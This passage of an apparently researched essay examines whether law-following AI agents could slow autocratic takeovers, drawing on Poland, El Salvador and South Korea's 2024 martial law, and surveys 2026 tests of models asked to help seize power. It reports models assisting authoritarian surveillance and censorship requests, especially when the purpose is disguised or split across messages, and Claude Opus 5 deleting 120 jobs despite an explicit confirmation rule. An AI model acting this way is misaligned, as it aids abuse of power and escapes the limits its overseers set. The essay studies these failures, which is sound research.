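On 24 July Duda vetoed the first two bills. Reuters' *Polish president unexpectedly vetoes judiciary reform* (2017) quotes him as saying that the reform would not strengthen "the sense of security and justice". PiS lacked the three fifths of votes in the Sejm needed to override him. A party with Fidesz's share of the seats could have done so the same week. The protests seem to have influenced him, but the Supreme Court bill would also have given great power to the justice minister, Duda's rival on the right. It is unclear which mattered more to him.

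The vetoes delayed PiS by about five months. Rappler's *Polish president approves controversial reform after vetoing two others* reported that Duda signed the third bill and promised his own versions of the other two. His versions became law that December, giving parliament control of the judicial council and lowering the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. The EU's Court of Justice acted faster than it had over Hungary's judges. In October 2018 it ordered Poland to suspend the early retirements while it considered the case, and the judges went back to work. They kept their posts because the order came within four months, before the government had replaced them all.

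PiS lost its majority on 15 October 2023, although it had used public television and state money heavily in its own favour. It was still the largest party, with 35.4 percent of the vote, but it won only 194 seats, and three opposition groups together won 248. Its lack of a supermajority probably mattered most. Poland's constitution requires proportional elections to the Sejm, and PiS did not have the votes to amend it, so it could not have rewritten the electoral law as Fidesz did.

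The same barriers now obstruct the new coalition's attempts at repair. It too lacks three fifths of the Sejm, and President Karol Nawrocki, who took office in 2025 with PiS's support, vetoed its bill on the judicial council in February 2026. He has also refused to receive the oaths of judges whom the new majority elected to the Tribunal. On 30 October 2026, amid protests and riots outside, some of these judges entered the building, and one of them suspended the Tribunal's president for 30 days. *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) describes the clash. A law-following agent at the door would have had to decide whether these judges or the Tribunal's president was entitled to give it orders.

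### El Salvador from 2021 to 2025

Bukele won the presidency in 2019 for a single five-year term. *From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) counts six provisions of El Salvador's constitution against consecutive re-election, including one that made the rules on alternation in the presidency unamendable. The constitutional judges confirmed the ban in 2014 and 2020.

In February 2021 Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats in the Legislative Assembly, exactly two thirds. The new Assembly removed all five constitutional judges on its first day, 1 May. The replacement judges reinterpreted the ban on re-election 125 days later, allowing Bukele to run for a second term. He won about 85 percent of the vote in February 2024.

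| Date | Step | What the law allowed | What critics dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2021 | The Assembly replaces all five constitutional judges | Two thirds of the Assembly may remove judges for causes set by law | The judges had no hearing, and the Assembly skipped the selection procedure for their successors |
| 3 September 2021 | The new judges allow consecutive re-election | These judges have the last word on the constitution | The ruling contradicts the text and earlier rulings, and its authors had no valid appointment |
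| 29 April 2024 and 29 January 2025 | Two successive Assemblies let a single Assembly amend the constitution | The old rule required votes by two Assemblies | No election took place between the votes |
| 31 July 2025 | The Assembly allows indefinite re-election | The new rule let one Assembly adopt and ratify an amendment | The ban on amending the rules on alternation was still in force |

The new judges reasoned that the ban applied to the previous president, not the sitting one. Few scholars outside the government accept this, and the US State Department called the ruling unconstitutional. But the dispute had no practical effect because no higher Salvadoran court could hear it.

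The rule that one Assembly had to adopt an amendment and the next had to ratify it by two thirds was a real obstacle. Nuevas Ideas first controlled the Assembly in May 2021, so it could not have completed an amendment until May 2024, three months after the presidential election. Bukele needed the court to get round this wait, and he would probably have had to sit the election out if the old judges had still been in office.

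Requiring two Assemblies was meant to let voters choose the second after seeing what the first had adopted. But the outgoing Assembly adopted the change abolishing this rule 85 days after the February 2024 election, in the last days of its term, so voters had already chosen the legislators who would ratify it. The next Assembly waited nine months to ratify the change, though it could have voted in its first week.

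### One evening in July 2025

The reform of 31 July 2025 removed the ban on consecutive terms, lengthened the presidential term from five to six years and abolished the run-off. It also cut Bukele's current term to three years, so that he could run under the new rules in 2027. It passed by 57 votes to 3. Olmedo says the whole process took three hours and 47 minutes. According to a report in the newspaper *El Diario de Hoy*, translated in El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025), it took a little over five hours, from 4.34 to 9.57 p.m.

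The Assembly had to publish the reform between adopting and ratifying it. The leader of Nuevas Ideas' deputies held up certificates that the official gazette had printed it that day, but the latest issue on the gazette's website was a week old, and the reform had still not appeared there by noon the next day. The publication requirement is meant to make a reform visible before it is ratified, but here it gave opponents no usable warning. The vote also came just before the August holidays.

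Opponents might have struggled even with more notice. About 67 percent of Salvadorans reported some or a lot of confidence in Bukele, largely because his government had crushed the gangs that once controlled many neighbourhoods. But about 58 percent thought criticising the president or the government could bring them trouble. The police have detained thousands of people under a state of emergency in force since March 2022. In the model, r was low, so a longer window would have helped opponents less than it would have in Poland.

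El Salvador votes on 28 February 2027. The electoral tribunal registered Bukele as a candidate in November 2026 after finding that he met "the constitutional and legal requirements" (Europa Press, *El TSE de El Salvador oficializa la inscripción de la candidatura*, 2026). Only two opposition candidates had come forward by August, and their parties together had less than 3 percent support (Colón and Ramazzini, *Bukele Seeks Third Term in February Facing No Opposition*, 2026).

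A law-following agent at the electoral tribunal would have had an argument for refusing to register Bukele, since the Assembly never repealed the clause that protects the rules on alternation. But an agent that predicted how the courts would rule would have registered him. Law-following agents would have had a much better opportunity to resist on the night of 1 May 2021. The five judges ruled that their own removal was unconstitutional, and police escorted their replacements into the Supreme Court building. Law-following police could have refused to escort them. The Assembly would then have had to give the judges a hearing and choose successors by the proper procedure, which might have taken months. With two thirds of the seats, Nuevas Ideas would probably still have replaced the judges, but perhaps too late for Bukele to run in 2024.

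### How votes, courts and waiting periods set the delay

| | Colombia | Poland | El Salvador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Majorities in Congress, but a referendum still needed | 72 short of two thirds in the Sejm | Two thirds of the Assembly |
| Constitutional court | Independent throughout | Independent for about 14 months | Replaced on the Assembly's first day |
| Waiting period | Court review before any referendum | None for ordinary laws | Votes by two Assemblies until January 2025 |
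| Result | No third term | No amendment, and defeat after eight years | Second term, then no limit on terms |

Uribe and Bukele were both very popular presidents who had friendly legislatures and wanted to stay in office. Their allies also made similar mistakes. In Colombia the House met before the gazette had printed the decree that summoned it, and in El Salvador the Assembly ratified a reform that the public could not yet find in the gazette. Colombia's judges counted the House's mistake as one reason to strike the law down, but El Salvador had no independent court left to consider the Assembly's mistake. Popularity therefore can't explain the difference between the two outcomes, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

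The delay seems to have depended mostly on how fast a leader could take over the constitutional court. That depended on votes in the legislature, but not always on having enough to amend the constitution. PiS never had two thirds of the Sejm, yet it gained control of the Tribunal because an ordinary majority elects constitutional judges as seats fall vacant. A high threshold for amendments protects a country less than it appears to if an ordinary majority can choose the judges who interpret the constitution.

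It also matters whether a measure needs a court's approval before it can go ahead. Colombia's referendum did, so Uribe would have had to act illegally to continue without it. In Poland, the law that the Tribunal had struck down stayed in force until the government published the ruling, so Szydło could keep it in force by delaying publication. When a measure needs a court's approval first, law-following agents have a clear reason to refuse to carry it out until the court approves.

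El Salvador's waiting period did not guarantee opponents an election, because the first Assembly could vote after its successor had been elected. The rule also needed an independent court to enforce it, so Bukele could avoid it in 2021 by replacing five judges.

Law-following agents would have been most useful while a court was still independent and the government had begun to defy it. That period lasted only a few hours in El Salvador but about a year in Poland, where agents could have applied many rulings that the government refused to publish.

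## South Korea in December 2024: an unlawful order that failed

Yoon Suk Yeol, who became president of South Korea in 2022, could not change the law as Orbán and Bukele did. The opposition Democratic Party alone held 170 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, according to Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025). On the night of 3 December 2024, Yoon declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to stop the Assembly from meeting. This was a self-coup, an attempt by a lawful officeholder to seize powers the law denies them. It collapsed in about six hours, partly because many of those who received his orders refused or stalled. The case therefore helps show how much law-following AI could hinder a takeover that depends on illegal orders.

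### The night of 3 December

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. The Assembly can end it with 151 votes, a majority of all its members. According to prosecutors, Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun told commanders to keep the number of legislators in the chamber below 150.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
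| 10.48 p.m. | The army first asks for clearance to fly troops to the Assembly |
| 10.53 p.m. | Yoon phones the deputy head of the intelligence service about arresting opponents |
| 11.04 p.m. | Police have blocked the Assembly's gates |
| 11.25 p.m. | The martial law commander bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| 11.31 p.m. | The helicopters get clearance |
| 11.50 p.m. | Helicopters reach the Assembly |
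| 12.36 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 12.48 a.m. | The Assembly opens its session |
| about 12.50 a.m. | Yoon orders two generals to break into the chamber and drag legislators out |
| 1.02 a.m. | All 190 legislators present vote to lift martial law |
| 1.18 a.m. | The last soldiers leave the Assembly |
| 4.30 a.m. | The cabinet ends martial law |

The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, used a livestream to ask citizens to come to the Assembly, and about 2,000 did. He and the speaker both climbed a fence to get in. Inside, staff piled furniture against the chamber doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. Of the 190 votes, 18 came from Yoon's party, but the opposition's 172 would have been enough.

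Yoon did not give up immediately. An aide to one of the generals heard him say on the phone that he could declare martial law two or three more times, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*. When Kim told him about 500 soldiers had gone to the Assembly, Yoon replied that he should have sent 1,000.

### Who refused, stalled or obeyed

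Colonel Kim Moon-sang was nowhere near the Assembly, but his refusal may have gained the most time. He turned down three requests to let the helicopters into restricted airspace, according to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. Nobody had explained what the flights were for. Clearance came 43 minutes after the first request. Without that delay, soldiers might have landed shortly after 11 p.m., almost two hours before the vote.

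Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the army's special forces, testified that Yoon phoned him and told him to break down the door and drag out the people inside. Kwak said he asked his field commanders whether to fire warning shots or cut the electricity, and that he agreed with them when they said no (Asia Business Daily, *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*). But one of his brigade commanders testified that Kwak had passed Yoon's order on to him (Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). Kim, the defence minister, denied that any such order existed. He claimed he had told commanders to bring out the "yowon" (commandos), not the "euiwon" (lawmakers), according to The Korea Times (2025).

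Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's record is also disputed. When he was ordered to remove legislators, he told the units still on their way not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that the defence ministry decorated him for refusing illegal orders. In August 2026 a special prosecutor charged him with taking part in the insurrection, because he had sent troops to the Assembly in the first place. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* quotes the prosecutors as saying his conduct "cannot be seen as refusal of orders".

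The police obeyed more readily. After the martial law proclamation banned political activity, Seoul's police commanders argued about whether it allowed them to keep legislators out of the National Assembly. One commander who had passed the bar exam said the proclamation had legal effect in an emergency, according to testimony in Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*. The Seoul commissioner then ordered his officers to follow it. Asia Business Daily also reports that another officer phoned headquarters to object that blocking legislators was a problem even with a proclamation, and that a superior told him to carry on.

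Results were mixed elsewhere. Troops entered the National Election Commission, took the phones of staff on duty and filmed its computer systems, but removed no servers. A legislator credited this to passive resistance in the unit, according to The Korea Times (2024). The Korea Times also describes a counterintelligence officer who judged his orders unlawful and turned back at a motorway rest stop. The interior minister, Lee Sang-min, relayed an order to cut off power and water to critical news outlets. The fire service never acted on it, and a court later sentenced Lee to seven years in prison, according to JURIST's *South Korea court sentences former minister to prison*.

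Many of these witnesses risked prison, so they had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance. But the outcome broadly supports their accounts, since soldiers were at the Assembly for more than an hour before the vote and did not stop it. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) credits decades of accountability after Gwangju, the city where the army killed protesters in 1980. Officers knew from the later trials that obeying an unlawful order could ruin them.

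### What the courts decided

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. In the ruling, which *SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* gives in English, the court found that there had been no emergency. Yoon complained of 22 impeachment motions against officials and of cuts to his budget, but only two impeachment trials were in progress and the Assembly had not yet voted on the budget. He had also broken procedure by telling some of his ministers about martial law without letting them discuss it, failing to get their signatures and failing to notify the Assembly. The judges attributed the Assembly's quick vote against martial law to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police".

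On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The other sentences included 30 years for Kim Yong-hyun and 12 for the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. The court acquitted two defendants because prosecutors had not proved that the pair shared the plot's purpose. It noted in Yoon's favour that the plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors want the death penalty, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

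One of Yoon's prison sentences is already final. He received seven years for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation afterwards to hide this, and using presidential guards to resist arrest, according to Kim Tong-hyung's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). In another case, over drones he sent across Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, an appeal court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

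Yoon won one case, in which prosecutors accused him of lying when he testified that he had always planned to hold a cabinet meeting. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026) reports the High Court's view that he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements for martial law. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in November 2026. So even a president about to send soldiers into parliament seems to have wanted some legal cover.

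### First counterfactual: AI henchmen carry out the orders

Suppose that AI henchmen had held the posts of the people who stalled. This is speculation, but the timeline makes it fairly concrete.

The henchman controlling the airspace would clear the flights at 10.48. Others would trace the phones of the politicians on the arrest list, which Cho Ji-ho says he refused to do because it was illegal. They would also cut off the newspapers' power and perhaps Lee's livestream. Soldiers would be at the chamber doors before most people had understood the news.

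Software cannot drag anyone out of a room, so Yoon would still have needed either robots or willing soldiers. He would not have needed many. According to the aide who overheard the calls, Yoon wanted four men to remove each legislator. Removing 40 of the 190 would have left the Assembly one vote short. That would have taken 160 soldiers working at the same time, and about 500 were there. Yoon thought he had sent too few, but the arithmetic suggests that he mainly lacked soldiers who would do it. (Barricades and lost time also helped. The order to clear the chamber came only about 12 minutes before the vote.)

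With henchmen, the vote would probably have failed that night, but Yoon might still have lost power. In a November 2024 survey, 58 percent of South Koreans wanted him to resign or face impeachment, and a large union federation called a general strike within hours of the declaration. His opponents, however, would have lost their quickest legal remedy, and their leaders might have been held in a military bunker.

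One observer said of the troops, in OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024), that the planners "did not realize that they're democratically trained citizen soldiers, not zombies". An army of AI henchmen would have no such training. Whether an army gets henchmen depends partly on what developers sell it. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models compares refusing to help with an illegitimate power grab to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. However, *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this document does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US military. Those models may well have other limits, but the public cannot check them as it can check a published constitution.

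### Second counterfactual: law-following agents read the decree

If law-following agents held the same posts, they would receive a presidential declaration and a general's proclamation, both in legal form, and would have a couple of hours to decide whether to obey. The last column below is a guess.

| Order | What an agent could know that night | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Fly troops into restricted airspace | Nobody has stated a purpose | Refuse until someone does |
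| Send troops to stand guard at the Assembly | Martial law allows the use of troops | Probably obey |
| Keep legislators out | The constitution lets the Assembly end martial law | Refuse |
| Arrest party leaders | Legislators are immune unless caught committing a crime | Refuse, unless meeting counts as a crime |
| Search the election commission | There is no warrant, but martial law can relax that rule | Uncertain |
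| Cut off newspapers' power and water | Martial law allows some control of the press | Uncertain |

The order to arrest legislators shows how a decree can mislead an agent. Yoon told the police chief that all the legislators were violating the proclamation and that he should arrest them, according to the indictment reported in Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Arrest Chief Cho, Member of National Assembly"*. By this argument, the ban on the Assembly's activities made attending the Assembly a crime, which removed the legislators' immunity. To reject the argument, an agent has to recognize that a general's proclamation cannot cancel a power that the constitution gives to parliament. The police commander who had passed the bar exam either failed to recognize this or chose to ignore it.

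An agent that predicted how the courts would rule should have recognised that the order was unlawful. Yoon did not control the Constitutional Court, which ruled against him unanimously 122 days later. In Hungary and El Salvador, the same method would have favoured the leader once he controlled the judges. If agents had instead had to accept the president's own reading of the law, Yoon could have secured their compliance with one phone call.

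Tests suggest that existing models handle blatantly illegal orders better than bad rules issued in proper form. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight language models received 322 requests designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90 percent. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, wrongly applied or made by a body with no right to make them. The models declined 75 percent of the time, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. They might also have refused to help a South Korean legislator get past the police. But those models were advising private users, and an agent asked to enforce a bad rule could behave differently.

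Even an agent that did not reach the right answer would have helped by asking for clarification and waiting, because the Assembly voted to end the emergency 2 hours and 35 minutes after the declaration. Delay would have helped because the Assembly could meet that night and end the emergency itself. The Reichstag could not do that after the fire in 1933, because Hindenburg had already dissolved it.

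Waiting only works if nobody can overrule the agent. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) assumes that a machine able to refuse orders will be part of a chain of command whose members can override its objection. On 3 December, South Korea's chain of command included Kim Yong-hyun, who three minutes after the declaration threatened to punish commanders for insubordination.

Agents would have found it much harder to refuse a more careful president. Yoon could have collected the ministers' signatures, notified the Assembly and exempted it from the decree's ban on political activity. Agents would then have had to judge whether the emergency was real. If North Korea had responded to the drones with an attack, the crisis would have been real, and few agents could have known that Yoon had provoked it. Even the agents that flew the drones would probably have seen an ordinary secret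 mission against an enemy.

South Korea has since made part of this judgement easier. Soldiers and police may no longer enter the Assembly's grounds without the speaker's consent, even under martial law, Michigan Public (2025) reports. An agent can apply that rule without deciding whether martial law is valid. In June 2026 the defence ministry was also considering rules to let soldiers object to orders of doubtful legality and refuse some of them, according to Hwang (2026), in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*

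### What blocking the illegal route was worth

Law-following AI is most valuable against a leader in Yoon's position, who has no legal route to take instead. In the earlier model, q is the chance that a leader never gets the necessary votes. For Yoon it was close to 100 percent, because the opposition controlled the Assembly and a constitutional amendment needs the votes of two thirds of its members and a referendum. If q is 95 percent and the other numbers are those assumed for a slow legal route, opponents have a 97 percent chance of stopping the takeover. They had only a 5 percent chance in the model when the leader could give an illegal order to AI henchmen. Closing the illegal route therefore raises their chance by 92 percentage points.

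For a leader with a disciplined supermajority, q is about zero, and the gain is only 40 points even if the legal route takes a year. Such a leader would have little reason to send soldiers to the Assembly anyway.

The gain also looks smaller when the agents are compared with the human staff who were there. If those staff had already given opponents an 80 percent chance of stopping Yoon, replacing them with law-following agents would have added at most 17 points. The agents would probably have done better than the police commanders who enforced the proclamation. But if the agents had judged the order to go to the election commission lawful, they might have done worse than the soldiers who dawdled on the way there.

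With even an ordinary majority of 151 loyal legislators, Yoon could have declared martial law and the National Assembly would not have voted to lift it. Nobody would have needed to keep the legislators out, so the agents would have lost their clearest ground for refusing.

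## What AI models do when asked to help someone take power

Law-following agents would have hindered Yoon only if they had refused his orders. During 2026 several researchers tested how general-purpose AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude respond to people who want help taking or keeping power. Developers train these models to avoid many kinds of harm, legal or illegal, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that would refuse on legal grounds alone.

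### Openly authoritarian requests

The political scientist Andrew Hall ran the first systematic test in March 2026 and described it in *The Dictatorship Eval*. He wrote 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments. Some requests would help officials track protesters or spread disinformation, and others would help companies do things like search users' data for critics to target.

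Hall worded his requests at six levels of difficulty and stated the aim outright at the lowest level. Other AI models graded each answer from 1 to 5, in rotation so that no model graded its own work. A score of 4 or 5 counted as resistance, meaning the model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part of the request. Hall had not yet compared the grades with human judgements when he published.

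Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 helped with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. When Hall spread a request over several messages, Claude and GPT still resisted every time, while DeepSeek always helped. The models generally resisted less as the purpose of a request became less obvious, and at the least obvious level all five helped almost every time.

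Newer versions have replaced all five models, so the individual scores are dated. The gap between suppliers may last longer, and it matters because a government that can choose its model can pick the one most likely to comply with its requests.

In one of Hall's scenarios, the user asks for help designing a court reform that ends judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary". Grok complied, which Hall counts as a failure. But a party with enough votes could pass such a reform legally, as Fidesz did with much of its programme. An agent designed to refuse only illegal requests might therefore do badly on this test even when it works as intended.

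ChatGPT looks much less strict in a study of surveillance. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 55 plainly worded requests to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May and got substantive guidance for 33. The study deliberately included requests that could be ordinary technical work, such as setting up facial recognition across several cameras, while Hall's direct requests made the political purpose obvious. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two results, though the researchers also used different versions of the model.

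### Anthropic's version of the test

Anthropic, which makes Claude, now scores its models on a measure called "Undermining liberal democracy". It covers willing cooperation with coups, self-coups, election tampering, and politically motivated surveillance, censorship or intimidation by a government. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, credits Hall's test as the inspiration for the measure.

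Hall wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic was using his test to train its models as well as to evaluate them. Anthropic's wording, "inspired by", doesn't establish that. If Hall is right, good scores on his original scenarios would be weaker evidence, because a model can learn the answers to a particular test. He wants future scenarios kept secret for this reason.

To produce the scores, Anthropic has one AI model play the user and try to draw out bad behaviour, while another rates the transcripts. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, this took about 3,200 sessions based on some 1,600 scenarios. The rating model scores nearly every session on every measure, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for undermining democracy. Anthropic therefore warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the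 model cooperated with misuse less than any other the company tested, and did not do significantly worse than earlier models on the democracy measure.

In the same tests, Opus 5 sometimes interpreted explicit instructions loosely, a habit that would be dangerous in an agent meant to follow the law. In one session, it had been told to get the user's explicit confirmation, in the current turn, before deleting anything. It reasoned that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" counted as confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs. Anthropic found that Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as its predecessor did. An agent that interprets its operating rules this loosely might treat a constitution the same way, especially when the official giving the order wants it to.

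### Requests that name no method

Most people who want more power don't say they are building a dictatorship. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests in neutral language. In a third of the requests, the user gains power without taking it from anyone. In another third, someone else loses power and the user gains nothing. In the rest, the user takes power from a person, a group or a whole society. *PowerBench* also included 192 control requests that shift no power but that a cautious model might decline anyway, such as a request for a violent story.

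Each request is about a hundred words long and ends by asking for help. The user gives no reason for wanting the power and names no method of getting it. In one example, a user who has just finished a doctorate wants to become an officer of the foundation that runs the country's largest open-access archive. The archive's contributors must currently vote on any change to the terms of access, but the foundation's board is rewriting the rules so that this officer alone will decide.

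| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control: no power shifts | 20.3% |

The first three types came in this order for all 24 models, although the models' overall refusal rates ranged from 1 to 35 percent. The models also refused more often when more people would lose power, rejecting 13.8 percent of requests to take it from one person and 41.3 percent of requests to take it from a society. They still helped in most of the society cases. Many of these requests describe ordinary ambition and would be absurd to refuse, so helping isn't necessarily a failing.

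The models were slightly more likely to refuse users who were already dominant, though Martorell and colleagues could detect this only by pooling all the power-shifting requests. Nationality also had a small effect. When requests pitted Americans and their allies against Chinese people and their allies, refusal rates differed by less than two percentage points depending on which side would lose.

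The odds that a model would refuse to help a user take power roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent rather than a human, the largest difference found. In a government staffed by agents, many requests will come from other agents, so this reluctance could slow down an illegal plan, as well as a great deal of legitimate work.

Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a preliminary check on eight models suggests that models refuse less often when it is on. They also recorded only the first answer, so their figures probably overstate how often a persistent user would fail to get help.

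PowerBench excluded explicitly illegal means from every request, so it can't show whether the legality of the means affects how models respond. Models still sometimes refused to help with a power grab, and they refused more often when the losing side was larger. A model that followed only the law would have little reason to do either.

### A test that would vary the law

None of these researchers tested whether models respond differently to the same power grab when only its legality changes. The argument about law-following AI depends on that comparison, because a leader who changes the law first would be asking AI agents to help with the same power grab after making it legal.

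A suitable test could use the earlier example of a president who wants to freeze the opposition's bank accounts. The researchers would invent a country, so that the model couldn't rely on what it knows about real governments, and give the model the text of the relevant statute. Two versions of the request would be identical except that in one the statute requires a warrant, which no judge has issued, and in the other the legislature has validly removed that requirement. A second pair would have the same legal difference but no political stakes, such as requests to freeze the accounts of a bankrupt shop. The table shows how two idealised agents would behave.

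| Request | Agent that follows only the law | Agent that refuses only power grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the opposition's accounts without a required warrant | Refuses | Refuses |
| Freeze them after the warrant rule has gone | Complies | Refuses |
| Freeze the shop's accounts without a required warrant | Refuses | Complies |
| Freeze them after the warrant rule has gone | Complies | Complies |

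Real models would probably fall between the two. Suppose researchers wrote 100 power-grab requests, each in a legal and an illegal version, and a model refused both versions in 60 pairs, only the illegal version in 28, only the legal version in 2, and neither in 10. The model would have refused 88 of the illegal requests, and in 60 of those 88 cases, or 68 percent, it would also have refused when the request was legal. For a perfect law-following agent, that figure would be zero. If it is high for the models that governments buy, changing the law would not be enough to make those models obey a leader.

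Further versions could test difficulties from the historical cases. In one, a court could strike down the new statute and the government could refuse to publish the ruling, as in Poland. In another, judges whom the president has just appointed could approve the new law, as in El Salvador. The researchers should also swap the roles, so that the opposition governs and the president's party loses its accounts, to test whether the model applies the same rule to both parties. And they should give the model working tools in a simulated ministry, since a model that objects in conversation may still carry out the task when it is assigned as routine work.

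### Refusing to help people break bad rules

The tests above concern people who want power, but Pattison and colleagues, whose experiment was mentioned earlier in connection with South Korea, studied people who want to escape the power of others.

Researchers had a language model write 1,290 short requests, each from someone who wants help breaking a rule. The rules come from 19 kinds of authority, from national governments and armies to landlords and clubs. In a control group, the rule is fair and properly applied. In the rest, an illegitimate authority made the rule, its content is unjust or absurd, officials apply it unfairly, or the user has a very good reason to be exempt. The researchers threw out any case in which a reasonable person could defend the rule.

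The requests went to 18 configurations of models from seven families. GPT-5.4 then sorted the answers by whether they gave advice the user could act on. Two human reviewers checked 200 of its decisions and agreed with nearly all of them.

| | Bad rules | Fair rules |
|---|---|---|
| All models | helped with 24.6% | helped with 4.2% |
| Grok 4 | helped with 58.0% | helped with 33.5% |

The models distinguish only weakly between good and bad rules. They helped most often when the authority was illegitimate, but even then only 32.9 percent of the time. The GPT-5.4 models helped with no more than 11 percent of requests to break bad rules. Grok helped with many more, but it also helped with a third of requests to break fair rules, so it seems to have been more permissive in general rather than better at judging rules.

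Caution about dangerous information explains some of the refusals. More than half of the requests called for knowledge that someone could misuse for other purposes, such as how to get round a security system. But when Pattison and colleagues excluded those requests, the models still declined 59.6 percent of the rest.

Two of the examples that defined the categories could come from a country sliding into autocracy. In one, a shopkeeper wants to evade a military junta's curfew. In the other, a journalist wants to get around censorship laws that an elected government passed during a political crisis. The second is a fair description of autocratic legalism. But most of the laws that Scheppele's autocrats pass would not have qualified for the test, because a reasonable person could defend them. Models would presumably be even less willing to help someone break a law whose injustice is hard to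 see.

### When the resisters become the lawbreakers

A leader who changes the law can make the government's acts legal and its opponents' acts illegal. On the morning of 27 February 1933, a law-following AI agent in the German police would have refused to arrest a newspaper editor without legal grounds, and another agent could have helped the editor print the next issue. Once the government had used the Reichstag Fire Decree to ban the paper, the first agent would have had legal grounds for the arrest, and the second would have had a reason to stop printing.

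This follows from the design, since a resister is the principal of the law-following agent they use, just as the president is the principal of the agents in a ministry. If opponents' agents start refusing their requests, the monthly rate of successful resistance (r in the earlier model) falls. Cutting r by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.04, would lower the opponents' chance of stopping a slow legal takeover from 45 to 38 percent. The takeover would have to last three months longer for their chance to return to 45 percent.

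The effect today is probably much smaller than that. In a legal takeover, much of what opponents do stays legal for a long time. Hungarians could sue, march and campaign throughout Orbán's 16 years, and they removed him by voting. South Koreans reached the Assembly in 2024 because a politician asked them to on a livestream. But people who come to rely on AI for printing, translation, payments and planning will lose more when it stops helping them. Pattison and colleagues add that much practical knowledge about getting round bad rules has accumulated in public online forums. If people instead ask models in private chats, and the models refuse, fewer answers will be posted where others can find them.

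Models that decline to help often suggest a lawful alternative, such as a complaint or a lawsuit. That advice would have been useful in Colombia in 2010, when the Constitutional Court was independent, but close to useless in El Salvador after the legislature replaced the constitutional judges in May 2021.

A government can also regulate what models refuse. China requires providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. The Chinese-developed models refused requests about China considerably more often than requests about foreign or fictional places. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request would help people act together than on whether it opposed the government. They were reluctant to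 help organise even peaceful pro-government rallies.

Liu and colleagues can't say how much of this pattern comes from regulation, because Chinese models also differ in their training data and design. But a government that did produce the pattern would make it harder for opponents to organise against a published bill. Those opponents could turn to a foreign model, at least until the government blocked it.

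One remedy would be to hold the state's AI agents to a stricter standard than private citizens' agents. An agent with access to tax records or weapons could be required to obey every law that limits its office, while a citizen's assistant would refuse to help only with serious crimes. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's smaller core of laws partly does this, because an agent bound only by the core could help someone break a minor regulation. But the core includes criminal law, so it wouldn't be enough if the new government made protest a crime. Loosening the rules further could do serious harm, as Grok's results suggest, because an assistant that helps dissidents evade the police would also help ordinary criminals unless it could tell them apart.

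### Refusals based on law and on values

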